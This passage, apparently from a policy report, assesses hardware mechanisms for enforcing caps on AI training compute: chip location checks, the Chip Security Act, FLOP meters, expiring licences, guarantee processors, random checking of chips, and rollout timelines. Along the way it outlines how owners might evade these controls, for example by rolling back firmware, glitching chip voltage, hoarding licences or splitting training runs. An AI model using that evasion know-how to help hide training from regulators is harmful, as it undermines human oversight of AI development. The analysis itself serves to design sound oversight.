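It is also unclear how much Fleet Intelligence relies on pings. The software runs on the computer that houses the chips and sends data about them to a cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the service infers location from this data and from communication delays, but Nvidia's announcement does not explain the method. The service belongs to Nvidia, whereas CSET wants an independent party to run the servers. An operator might also leave the software off machines it wanted to hide, and Nvidia would have to compare the reports with its sales records or visit the site to notice. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers after delivery.

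### The Chip Security Act

A company can drop a requirement it imposed on its customers, so supporters of location verification want a law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who says that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

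According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-performance chips in two export-control classes to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These might include export certificates, regular check-ins with a server, or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Transformer reports that the deadline for implementation would be 180 days after the bill becomes law.

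The bill allows alternatives to pings. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, lists among them on-site audits and certification by American companies that keep secure control of their chips. Data centres with no outside network connection could comply in these ways. Companies would hold the location data themselves and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

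Nvidia has said that it wants no "kill switches" in its chips, meaning functions that would let someone disable them remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly forbids them, but the clause it quotes does not ban them. It only bars anyone from construing the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The bill would not oblige exporters to sell chips that an authority could disable, so a government that wanted to enforce a compute cap by switching chips off would need another law.

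In November 2026, the bill was one of three chip security bills that senators might include in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. It was still before Congress at the end of the month.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*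 (2026).

Foster's recollection would be weak evidence on its own, because he is a sponsor of the bill. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the company now requires some customers to use a location tool. This makes it hard to defend the claim that location verification is infeasible. It is more reasonable to call it untested, because a demonstration on a few chips does not show how a system would cope with determined smugglers and a worldwide fleet. The Action Fund objects that trade groups want proof at global scale before the system is deployed at that scale. The testing period that CSET proposes would be one way to resolve this.

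### What location checks can do for a cap

Location checks would help an authority keep count of the chips it knows about. Each chip has its own key, so an owner cannot use one chip to answer for two. If a registry shows that a company bought 10,000 accelerators for a data centre, regular pings can confirm that all 10,000 are still working somewhere in the area. Inspectors could then make fewer visits and concentrate on places where the count does not match the registry.

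When a registered chip stops responding to check-ins, the authority cannot tell whether it is broken, in storage or in a secret data centre. This warning is more useful when the cap is higher, because a secret site takes longer to reach it. A site with 10,000 H100s would need 29 days to reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP, so weekly check-ins would leave the authority about three weeks to find it. The same site would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in three days, perhaps before anyone noticed a missed check-in.

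Chips that were never registered would trigger no warning. These include accelerators already smuggled and those from manufacturers outside the scheme. According to Transformer, China reportedly planned to triple its production of AI chips within a year, and American law could not easily require location checks in those chips.

A chip can also report its location accurately while taking part in a forbidden training run. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running regional cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Knowing where to send an inspector still has some value, so the article goes too far in rejecting location tracking altogether on these grounds. But an authority enforcing a cap on training runs would need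 other evidence of what the chips were doing.

The present schemes would do little to help enforce a domestic cap. The Chip Security Act applies to exports, and Nvidia's requirement applies to foreign neoclouds, so neither covers an American developer's data centres in the United States. A regulator could demand a list of the developer's chips and send someone to count them, so it would make little sense to delay a domestic cap until location pings were available.

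The case for pings is much stronger when the buyer is foreign, because the seller can make regular replies a condition of future sales. A front company that wants only one shipment may have disappeared by the time its chips miss a check-in, but the missed check-in might still lead investigators to the distributor that supplied the chips.

Pings offer the least assurance against a rival state, which may have the resources to fake locations and can keep undeclared chips offline. The United States and China could each run landmark servers, much as Scher and colleagues propose that they verify compliance separately, but for Nvidia's chips both would still rely on keys that an American company had installed.

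## Metering and licensing what chips compute

Location checks cannot show what a chip is computing. Researchers have proposed other chip features to measure or limit the computation itself. Some would record how much a chip computes or save traces of the model it is training, and others would stop the chip when its owner's license expires.

### Counters already in the H100

The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips, according to Ansari, who cites a report from the research organisation RAND. Data-centre operators use such counters to see how efficiently their chips are working. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate FLOP from a counter that records how much of the time a chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are busy. Together with the clock speed, this gives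 the share of peak FLOP/s that the chip is achieving. Multiplying that share by the peak and by the running time gives the estimate. The method requires no changes to the software on the chip, and it was checked in controlled experiments and on a working fleet.

The operator of that fleet wanted an accurate figure, but the counters offer little protection against an operator who falsifies the figure to hide a training run. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest basis for a meter if the owner is hostile.

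A trustworthy meter would also need a count that never goes down and that survives a loss of power, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Otherwise an owner could reset the count by switching the chip off, or cut the power just before the chip saved a new value. Someone might also tamper with the wires that carry the signal to the meter. One defence is to measure several things at once, such as clock cycles, energy and memory transfers, and to penalise the owner if the measurements are inconsistent. The chip also has to sign the reading with its secret key, as it does in a location check.

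### Licences that run out

An authority could also ration computation without watching it. In offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a signed permission that expires. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, all signed by a regulator. The chip handles it as follows:

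1. When the chip starts up, or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks for a new licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. It records the licence as used and adds the cycles to the allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops until its owner supplies another licence.

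Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week of use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use. Such a licence does not reveal what the chip is computing, but it limits how much the chip can compute. In a week at its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need at least about 17,000 of these licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use offline licensing in this way for their "pause button". A regulator or treaty body would set FLOP quotas and withhold renewals when it wanted training to stop.

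Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions of its chips, so the commercial model is not new. It is less clear whether the lock would hold against a determined owner. If the chip has secure memory, the checks in step 2 prevent an owner from forging a licence, reusing it or copying it to other chips. An owner could still try to install older firmware that lacks the lock. Many chips prevent this with a version counter that cannot go backwards, and Petrie infers from Nvidia's product literature that the H100 is one of them. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences, which is a reason to require signatures from several regulators. An owner could also save up licences and keep training after the regulator stopped issuing them, unless the chips had to prove that they had used the old ones first.

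Physical attacks are harder to rule out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common one. The attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature, which can make the check pass when it should fail. Petrie expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That may be more reassuring when the chips belong to a small front company than when they belong to a government.

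*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of copies of the lock, called "security blocks", into each chip. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as some of its additions or the routing of data. Its allowance is zero whenever the chip is switched on. To get a larger allowance, the block generates a random number, the owner sends it to the authority, and the authority returns a licence valid only for that number. The allowance then falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops the part of the work it controls. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

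The blocks stop working when permission fails to arrive, rather than when they receive a shutdown signal, because an owner could block that signal by keeping the chip offline and shielded. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against attackers who manipulate a block's voltage or deduce secrets from its power use. The blocks would also require new chips, whereas firmware could work on some existing ones.

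### A processor that watches the chip

Neither kind of licence can distinguish a forbidden training run from a year of answering customers' questions. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to make that distinction. The 2024 memo on Yoshua Bengio's website sketched the idea, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed it. A separate "guarantee processor" sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone breaks in, the enclosure erases the secret keys that the device uses to sign its reports, and it could also destroy the accelerator by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

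The guarantee processor would issue signed "receipts" for the work it had observed. Several processors could combine their receipts into a single statement, for example that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. The processor could also enforce the limit by blocking any operation that would take a training run above it. It could exempt small clusters from most rules if their outside connections were too slow for them to join a larger cluster.

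Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all of the chip's traffic through another processor would slow it down. Better engineering would not stop a developer from combining trained models or training them further on other hardware once they leave the protected devices. Petrie and colleagues guess that this would help a developer no more than a tenfold increase in compute would, and suggest setting the limits with a margin.

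### Adding up one run across a cluster

Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a company has 10,000 H100s, each with an accurate meter. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and could reach the cap on day 29. Each meter would then read about 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the limit, so no single reading would look suspicious.

Adding the readings together gives the company's total computation, but not how much went into any one model. After 60 days the total is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If all of it went into training one model, the company has used about twice the cap. But the company might say, as in an example from Petrie and Aarne, that it used 80% of the computation to serve customers and 20% for training. The training would then come to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the cap. The meters would give the same readings in both cases, so the authority has to find out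 which chips contributed to the same model.

Petrie and Aarne would measure the computation behind a result by tracking data as it moves between chips. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of every chip whose work could have influenced its data, with a count of that chip's computation. When a chip sends results to another, it sends its log too. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher count. The sum of the counts is the total computation that could have gone into the result.

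Each log needs a separate entry for each contributing chip to prevent double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's running total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. Even for a million chips, the log would take only about 30 megabytes.

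In the example, chips that only served customers would never exchange data with the training run, so they would not appear in its log. If all 10,000 chips had worked on one model, their entries would add up to 10^25 FLOP on day 29, and the processors could halt the run then.

A developer could still try to split the run by stopping just below the cap, saving the model, and loading it into a "new" run with the model disguised as training data. The log would then start again from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor should inspect large amounts of incoming data, or that the devices should accept only data that is several months old. They calculate that with a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to complete, in stages, a run ten times the limit. The delay would slow a violator down a great deal, but it would also inconvenience any honest developer who needed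 fresh data and did not want an auditor to see it.

### Checking a sample of chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that doesn't need a running total or a report from every chip. (Chinchilla was a language model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.) During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, the firmware would copy those weights to the owner's storage and save a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only an identical copy can produce. The moments would be random because an owner who knew them in advance could swap in false weights.

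The owner would also have to keep a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose chips at random from a register, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the owner would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to the fingerprinted weights. The inspectors would test whether the transcript was genuine, partly by repeating some of the training, and could then work out how much computation the run had used.

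They would not have to check every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them and one trace is enough. Suppose a forbidden run uses n of an owner's C chips, and each of the n has a probability r of having saved a fingerprint. A randomly chosen chip then holds evidence with probability nr/C. To catch the run with probability p, the inspectors have to check at least s chips, where

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − nr/C)

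Shavit applied a fuller version of this formula to a run of about 10^25 FLOP. On H100s working at their full 16-bit peak, the run takes 115,000 chip-days, or about 3,800 chips for 30 days. If the firmware saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have at least one by the end of the run. If the owner has 100,000 chips, each check has a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, and about 63 checks a month give a 90% chance of catching the run. That is 771 checks a year, equivalent to less than 1% of the owner's chips.

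The same owner would need 60 checks a year for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23. Sampling therefore works well for a high cap but poorly for the lowest caps. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could look for runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

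These figures need some adjustment for a strict cap. A fingerprint taken before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, and catching smaller violations would require inspectors to check about twice as many chips. The scheme is also designed to detect a run within 30 days of its end, which may be soon enough for a domestic cap but not for one that binds a rival state. Shavit suggests lowering the threshold and sampling continuously if the authority wants to intervene before a run ends.

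Several technical problems also remain. The firmware has to find the weights in the chip's memory, and it has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling. Shavit accepts that, until someone solves this, some chips would have to be exempt and the guarantee would cover only chips that owners let inspectors monitor. The method for testing transcripts also needs more research.

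### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari published ratings of 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and put nearly all of these designs in the third of four categories. Some mechanisms appear more than once because their rating depends on the version.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; recognising AI training when operators cooperate; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cloud providers' control of access; export controls; legal licensing based on reports; monitoring of chip factories and limits on their equipment |
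| Near-term | Recognising AI training despite evasion; power monitoring that identifies AI work; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; chip registries; attestation with commercial hardware; outside limits on cluster size; full control of chip production |
| Requires R&D | On-chip FLOP metering; attestation of what a chip runs; proof of training, including Shavit's scheme; flexHEGs; attestation that can resist a state; tamper-resistant location hardware; off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
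| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; networking limits built into chips; remote disablement, as a political matter |

"Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. That rating may slightly understate the readiness of flexHEGs, since Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements. But a power sensor is much less than a sealed processor that can trace a training run across thousands of chips. The May 2026 work on estimating FLOP across a fleet likewise makes existing counters more useful but no harder to falsify. Offline licensing in firmware may be closer to use than its rating suggests, because Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop. Ansari applies a stricter standard, under which such a lock would have to withstand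 an owner with a laboratory.

### When a cap needs a meter

Premise 2 of the argument for waiting is that catching violations requires knowing where chips are and what they compute. Enforcing a cap, however, only requires the authority to know that the chips did not carry out a forbidden run, and it can sometimes establish this without learning what they did instead.

Chips that are switched off do not need a meter. An inspector can disconnect them, seal the equipment and check that the building draws no power. A cap on cluster size does not need a meter either, since inspectors can count chips and trace cables. Some sites are also too small to matter under a high cap, such as one with a thousand H100s under a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

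The last exemption is safe only if small sites cannot work together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a violator might spread a run over many sites with around 5,000 chips each. They suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips instead. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a slow external link, which would carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. They believe this would require physical access to the site and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the owner's code.

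Metering matters most when an owner the authority does not trust keeps many chips busy with permitted work. Even then, the owner does not have to account for every hour. In what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", it documents enough of its chips' work to show that too little time remains for a violation. The company with 10,000 H100s has 600,000 chip-days available over 60 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 290,000 chip-days at 40% utilisation, so under a cap of that size the company has to account for just over half of its total. Under a cap of 10^24 it would have to account for more than 95%, and under a cap of 10^27 for none. Over a full year, the share under the 10^25 cap rises to 92%, because unexplained time accumulates. A cautious authority would demand more, since chips can work faster than assumed here and a violator could combine unexplained time at several sites.

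Meters could provide the documentation, but so could staff, inspectors or equipment elsewhere in the data centre. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical mechanisms that do not exist yet, although they also say most of the methods they review need years of research. Premise 2 is therefore weakest for high caps and for idle chips, and strongest for a low cap on a busy data centre.

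The counters already in chips may be good enough for domestic developers. A company that falsified them would commit fraud on top of its violation, and the engineers who did the work would have to stay silent. Ansari recommends adapting existing counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

Licensing suits foreign buyers better than metering does. The exporter does not need to know what each chip is doing if it can decline to renew the licence of a buyer who refuses inspections or cannot account for missing chips. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that hardware that reveals tampering without preventing it might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

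A rival state can afford the most sophisticated attacks. Ansari notes that its laboratories could rewire individual chips but could hardly rewire thousands economically, and considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat. Because of this threat, China would have little reason to trust a sealed American processor inside its data centres, and the United States would be equally wary of a Chinese one. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the guarantee processor's design to be public, and they want experts from each side to take sample devices apart and compare them with the published design.

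## How soon such features could reach new chips

Premise 4 of the argument for waiting is that functions in the chip will not cover the world's chips for years. How many years depends partly on how quickly the functions could get into new chips. A manufacturer can reprogram the security functions already in its chips, an outside team can attach a separate device to the server, or designers can build the function into the next generation of silicon. Published estimates range from three months to twelve years, mostly because they consider different routes and different attackers.

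### Firmware

Writing the code is the fastest step. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for offline licensing would take roughly three months and a robust version about six. Offline licensing would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise what a chip was computing. For location checks, Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months.

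Security testing comes next. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, suggests a public prize for anyone who finds security flaws in today's AI chips, so testing could begin before the new code is ready. The manufacturer then has to sign the firmware, because chips with secure boot check for a signature at start-up and run only signed firmware. Production does not have to change, so new chips could ship with the feature almost immediately.

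A legal mandate may take longer than the engineering. The Chip Security Act sets a 180-day deadline for location verification. According to CSIS, it also has a second phase, in which the government could within two years require anti-tamper features or functions that slow a chip down, if a study by the Commerce and Defense departments supported them.

Firmware could soon locate a chip or ration its use. Proving how much computation went into a training run is harder. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the security functions that could verify work done on Nvidia's chips did not yet support jobs that ran on several chips.

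### Devices added to servers

Adding a device avoids redesigning the accelerator, but somebody still has to design, test and manufacture the device and install it in the servers. Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects: an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, a trustworthy guarantee processor, a way to log computation across many chips, and software that checks the logs against the rules. They expect a usable enclosure to take one to three years. Their staffing estimates for the four projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. If labour were the only constraint, a team of 50 could finish in less than two years.

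The larger uncertainty is whether the device would fit into a working data centre. An enclosure that keeps attackers out also obstructs the technicians who repair the server, and Petrie and Aarne want more research on how often AI accelerators need maintenance. If the device fits easily, they expect deployment within two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until chip designers built the function into their chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate a slightly shorter lead time of one to three years for a secure processor and enclosure.

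### New silicon

A function inside the chip is harder to attack than an added device, but it takes longer to introduce. Aarne, Fist and Withers found that leading chips already had much of what was needed. The main difficulty was physical security, meaning hardware that reveals or resists tampering. They estimated that leading firms would take 18 months to four years to solve this, and that the feature would take about four more years to spread widely enough. Ansari adopts this estimate.

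The 18 months cover only the technical work, so chips with the feature would go on sale later. One objection to the Chip Security Act, reported by Transformer, is that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture every one to two years, according to the forecasting essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, so a feature that misses one generation has to wait for the next.

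Petrie and Aarne estimated a similar total, 3.7 to 7.9 years, by another method. They allowed one to four years to change all the leading designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. Aarne worked on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Scher and Thiergart give a shorter estimate of two to five years, which includes the time for the new chips to make up most of the stock.

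### Progress since 2024

Aarne, Fist and Withers published their estimate in January 2024. If the leading firms had started then, they would have finished development by mid-2025 in the fast case and would finish in January 2028 in the slow one. But according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, chip companies have not led the work on tamper protection. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders in November 2024, less than half of the smallest budget that Petrie and Aarne later suggested. A team demonstrated an early prototype the same month. When the essay, whose forecasts start from early 2026, was written, no flexHEG projects were active. Two start-ups were working on physical protection for servers and on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it.

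Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That date now looks out of reach for anything more ambitious than firmware. Firmware and software are further along, since Nvidia already has a location tool and requires some customers to use it.

Later estimates give little reason to expect faster progress on the harder features. Ansari's 2026 paper repeats the CNAS figures. In 2025, Harack and colleagues allowed five years of serious effort for verifying rules on data-centre computing. If that effort began now, it would run to the end of 2031. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, such as checking that a finished chip matches its published design, making suitable network taps and persuading manufacturers to adopt secure designs. They expect determined violators to be able to get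 around both on-chip functions and added devices until there is substantial progress on these problems.

The essay forecasts that tamper-proof chips could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037, and add-on devices that only reveal tampering between 2029 and 2033, though it describes these dates as "what seems possible, not likely". It also interprets a table in the CNAS report as allowing four to eight years to develop chips that could withstand attacks by a state, much longer than the report's headline figure. It then subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, which seems generous because the main project had stalled.

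### A timeline from December 2026

The early case assumes that work starts immediately, with enough money and the manufacturers' help:

- Firmware takes six months, including testing.
- Added devices take one year, the lower figure from Scher and Thiergart.
- New silicon takes two years, with 18 months of security work overlapping a short design cycle.
- Chips without the feature stop being useful for frontier training 2.7 years later.

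The late case assumes that nobody starts until a law requires the feature, at the end of 2027:

- Firmware takes six months to write and another year to test and repair. The extra year is a guess.
- Added devices take four years, the upper figure from Petrie and Aarne.
- New silicon takes four years and then misses a chip generation, which costs two more.
- Chips without the feature remain useful for another four years.

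| Route | New chips have the feature (early case) | New chips have the feature (late case) | Chips without it stop mattering (early case) | Chips without it stop mattering (late case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | mid-2027 | mid-2029 | early 2030 | mid-2033 |
| Added devices | end of 2027 | end of 2031 | late 2030 | end of 2035 |
| New silicon | end of 2028 | end of 2033 | late 2031 | end of 2037 |

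The last two columns assume that nobody updates or modifies older chips. A legislature might never pass the law, so the late case is not the worst one. The dates for new silicon are too early if the chips have to withstand attacks by a state. If development of such chips takes four to eight years and the other assumptions stay the same, they would first ship between the end of 2030 and the end of 2037.

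Premise 4 therefore holds for only some features. New chips could come with location checks or simple licensing within months, if the manufacturer agreed. A trustworthy record of how much computation went into each model would take at least a year and probably several.

### What could cause delays

Manufacturers have the most power over the firmware route because only they can sign the code. Trade associations want years of further review before any location mandate, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nvidia's resistance may be weakening. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that, along with the new requirement for foreign cloud companies, Nvidia announced it would hire a chief compliance officer answering to the chief executive and the board.

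Customers may also object. Petrie and Aarne guess that customers would ordinarily accept an extra cost of 1–2%, or 5% if a regulation demanded it. False alarms could be a bigger nuisance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an error that is rare on one chip becomes a practical problem in a cluster of thousands. If each chip raised a false alarm once every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly three a day. O'Gara and colleagues add that many leading developers want to disconnect their most sensitive systems from outside networks, which would make regular location pings awkward to answer.

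Foreign buyers worry that a security function gives another government a way in. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a precedent, the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted as a security device and which contained a backdoor for government officials. Open designs and sample inspections might reassure buyers, but both would take time, and a government that wanted to promote its own chip industry might reject the features anyway.

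An American mandate would not cover accelerators that Chinese companies design and manufacture in China. Ansari finds that some experts place Chinese manufacturing generations behind, while others report chips that approach recent Western designs. The supply chain still favours a mandate. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins an accelerator to its memory, and that no alternative exists at a comparable scale. Ansari expects this concentration to last until somewhere between 2032 and 2036. In the late case for new silicon, chips without the feature would still be useful in 2037, and by then other manufacturers might be supplying more of them. A treaty could cover Chinese-made accelerators only if China imposed the same requirement on its own companies.

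A feature may be secure enough for export control long before it is secure enough for a treaty. MIRI points out that current chips were not designed to protect their secret keys from a well-resourced attacker. CNAS therefore proposes starting with firmware on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. The next stage would be hardware that reveals tampering during occasional inspections, followed by chips that resist tampering and so need fewer inspections. An exporter could thus start imposing conditions on foreign buyers in 2027, and firmware would probably be enough for a domestic regulator. A cap on a rival state that refused inspections would have to wait for the tamper-resistant chips.

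### What could make it faster

More money would do more to speed up the added devices than to shorten the manufacturing cycle. Petrie and Aarne think many parts of their four projects could proceed in parallel, and a larger budget would also pay for backup designs in case the preferred one failed. A government that treated the problem as an emergency could easily afford this, since even $100 million is about the price of 3,000 H100s.

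A mandate would force manufacturers to add the features, but an incentive might work sooner. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest that the US Commerce Department promise chip companies better access to export markets if they install particular security features. This would require no public spending and would give the companies a reason to begin before Congress acted. Aarne, Fist and Withers also point out that a government does not have to use the features as soon as chips have them. It could require the features now and decide later which cap, if any, to enforce with them.

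Ansari warns that rules that depend on immature mechanisms would be unenforceable and would damage regulators' credibility, and recommends funding the research first. But Ansari does not recommend waiting to regulate, since domestic rules can start with tools that already work.

AI could also speed up the engineering, a possibility that *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions without estimating the time saved. AI systems would presumably help more with writing firmware, designing circuits and searching for flaws than with building or installing chips. Even if they cut the design time for new chips to almost nothing, older chips would remain useful for frontier training for roughly three or four years after the new ones went on sale.

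## The accelerators already in use

Even if every chip sold from tomorrow had a trustworthy meter, the chips companies already own would still lack one. The second half of premise 4 therefore depends on how many older accelerators there are, how long they stay in use and whether anyone knows where they are.

### The world's stock and its owners

Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" worldwide. Of these, they attribute 15.7 million to named companies, 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports.

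Accelerators must, however, be counted in H100-equivalents rather than chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, which makes the total about 20 million. Sales data from Epoch AI show that Nvidia and Huawei had sold at least 1.5 million chips of models meant for China by the end of 2024, already more than 1.12 million. Most were H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's capacity, so all the chips together came to only about 430,000 H100-equivalents.

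Anyone counting chips has to account for differences in their computing power. By the end of 2024, Google had bought about 2.3 million TPU v5es, one model of its own accelerator, which together have the computing power of about 450,000 H100s. One chip of a newer model, the TPUv7, is equivalent to 2.3 H100s.

In H100-equivalents, ownership at the end of 2025 looked like this. The second and third rows are what remains after subtracting the published figures.

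| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 9.3 million | 46% |
| Other named companies, including xAI | about 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the total, and Google's TPUs supplied almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's own chips made up much of the remainder. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips.

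These numbers are encouraging for a domestic cap in the United States. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use and rent most of it from these companies and other cloud providers. A regulator could therefore learn a good deal about the leading developers by questioning a few cloud providers.

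The 15.7 million is an estimate, and nobody traced individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI took analysts' estimates of how much of Nvidia's revenue came from each large customer (21% for Microsoft, for example) and converted the money into chips. The margins of error are too large for anyone to detect 10,000 missing chips from these public figures. For Google's TPUs alone, the range runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread wider than China's entire holding. Epoch AI also estimated that Nvidia had sold 2.54 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 3 million.

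A chip can also be missing for an innocent reason, such as not yet being in use. Epoch AI estimated that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming that chips enter use three months after sale. Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it, either. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the stock, though it looked only for large, visible ones.

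Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including chips that China makes itself. The 10% does not necessarily contradict the 5% in the table, which counts capacity by owner rather than location and stops at the end of 2025. Still, the newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls this question "unanswered", and a treaty would need an answer that both sides accepted.

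### How fast new chips would outnumber the old

The stock has grown a great deal since the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total ever sold will too, rising from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million at the end of 2026.

Suppose that every new chip has some feature from then on, and that no owner updates or retires an old one. If the stock grows by a factor g each year, the share without the feature after t years is

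uncovered share = 1 / g^t

With g at 2.5, the uncovered share falls to 40% after one year and to 16% after two. Nvidia's foreign customers, Google's data centres and everyone else would mostly be using covered chips before the end of 2028, but the number of uncovered chips would not have changed.

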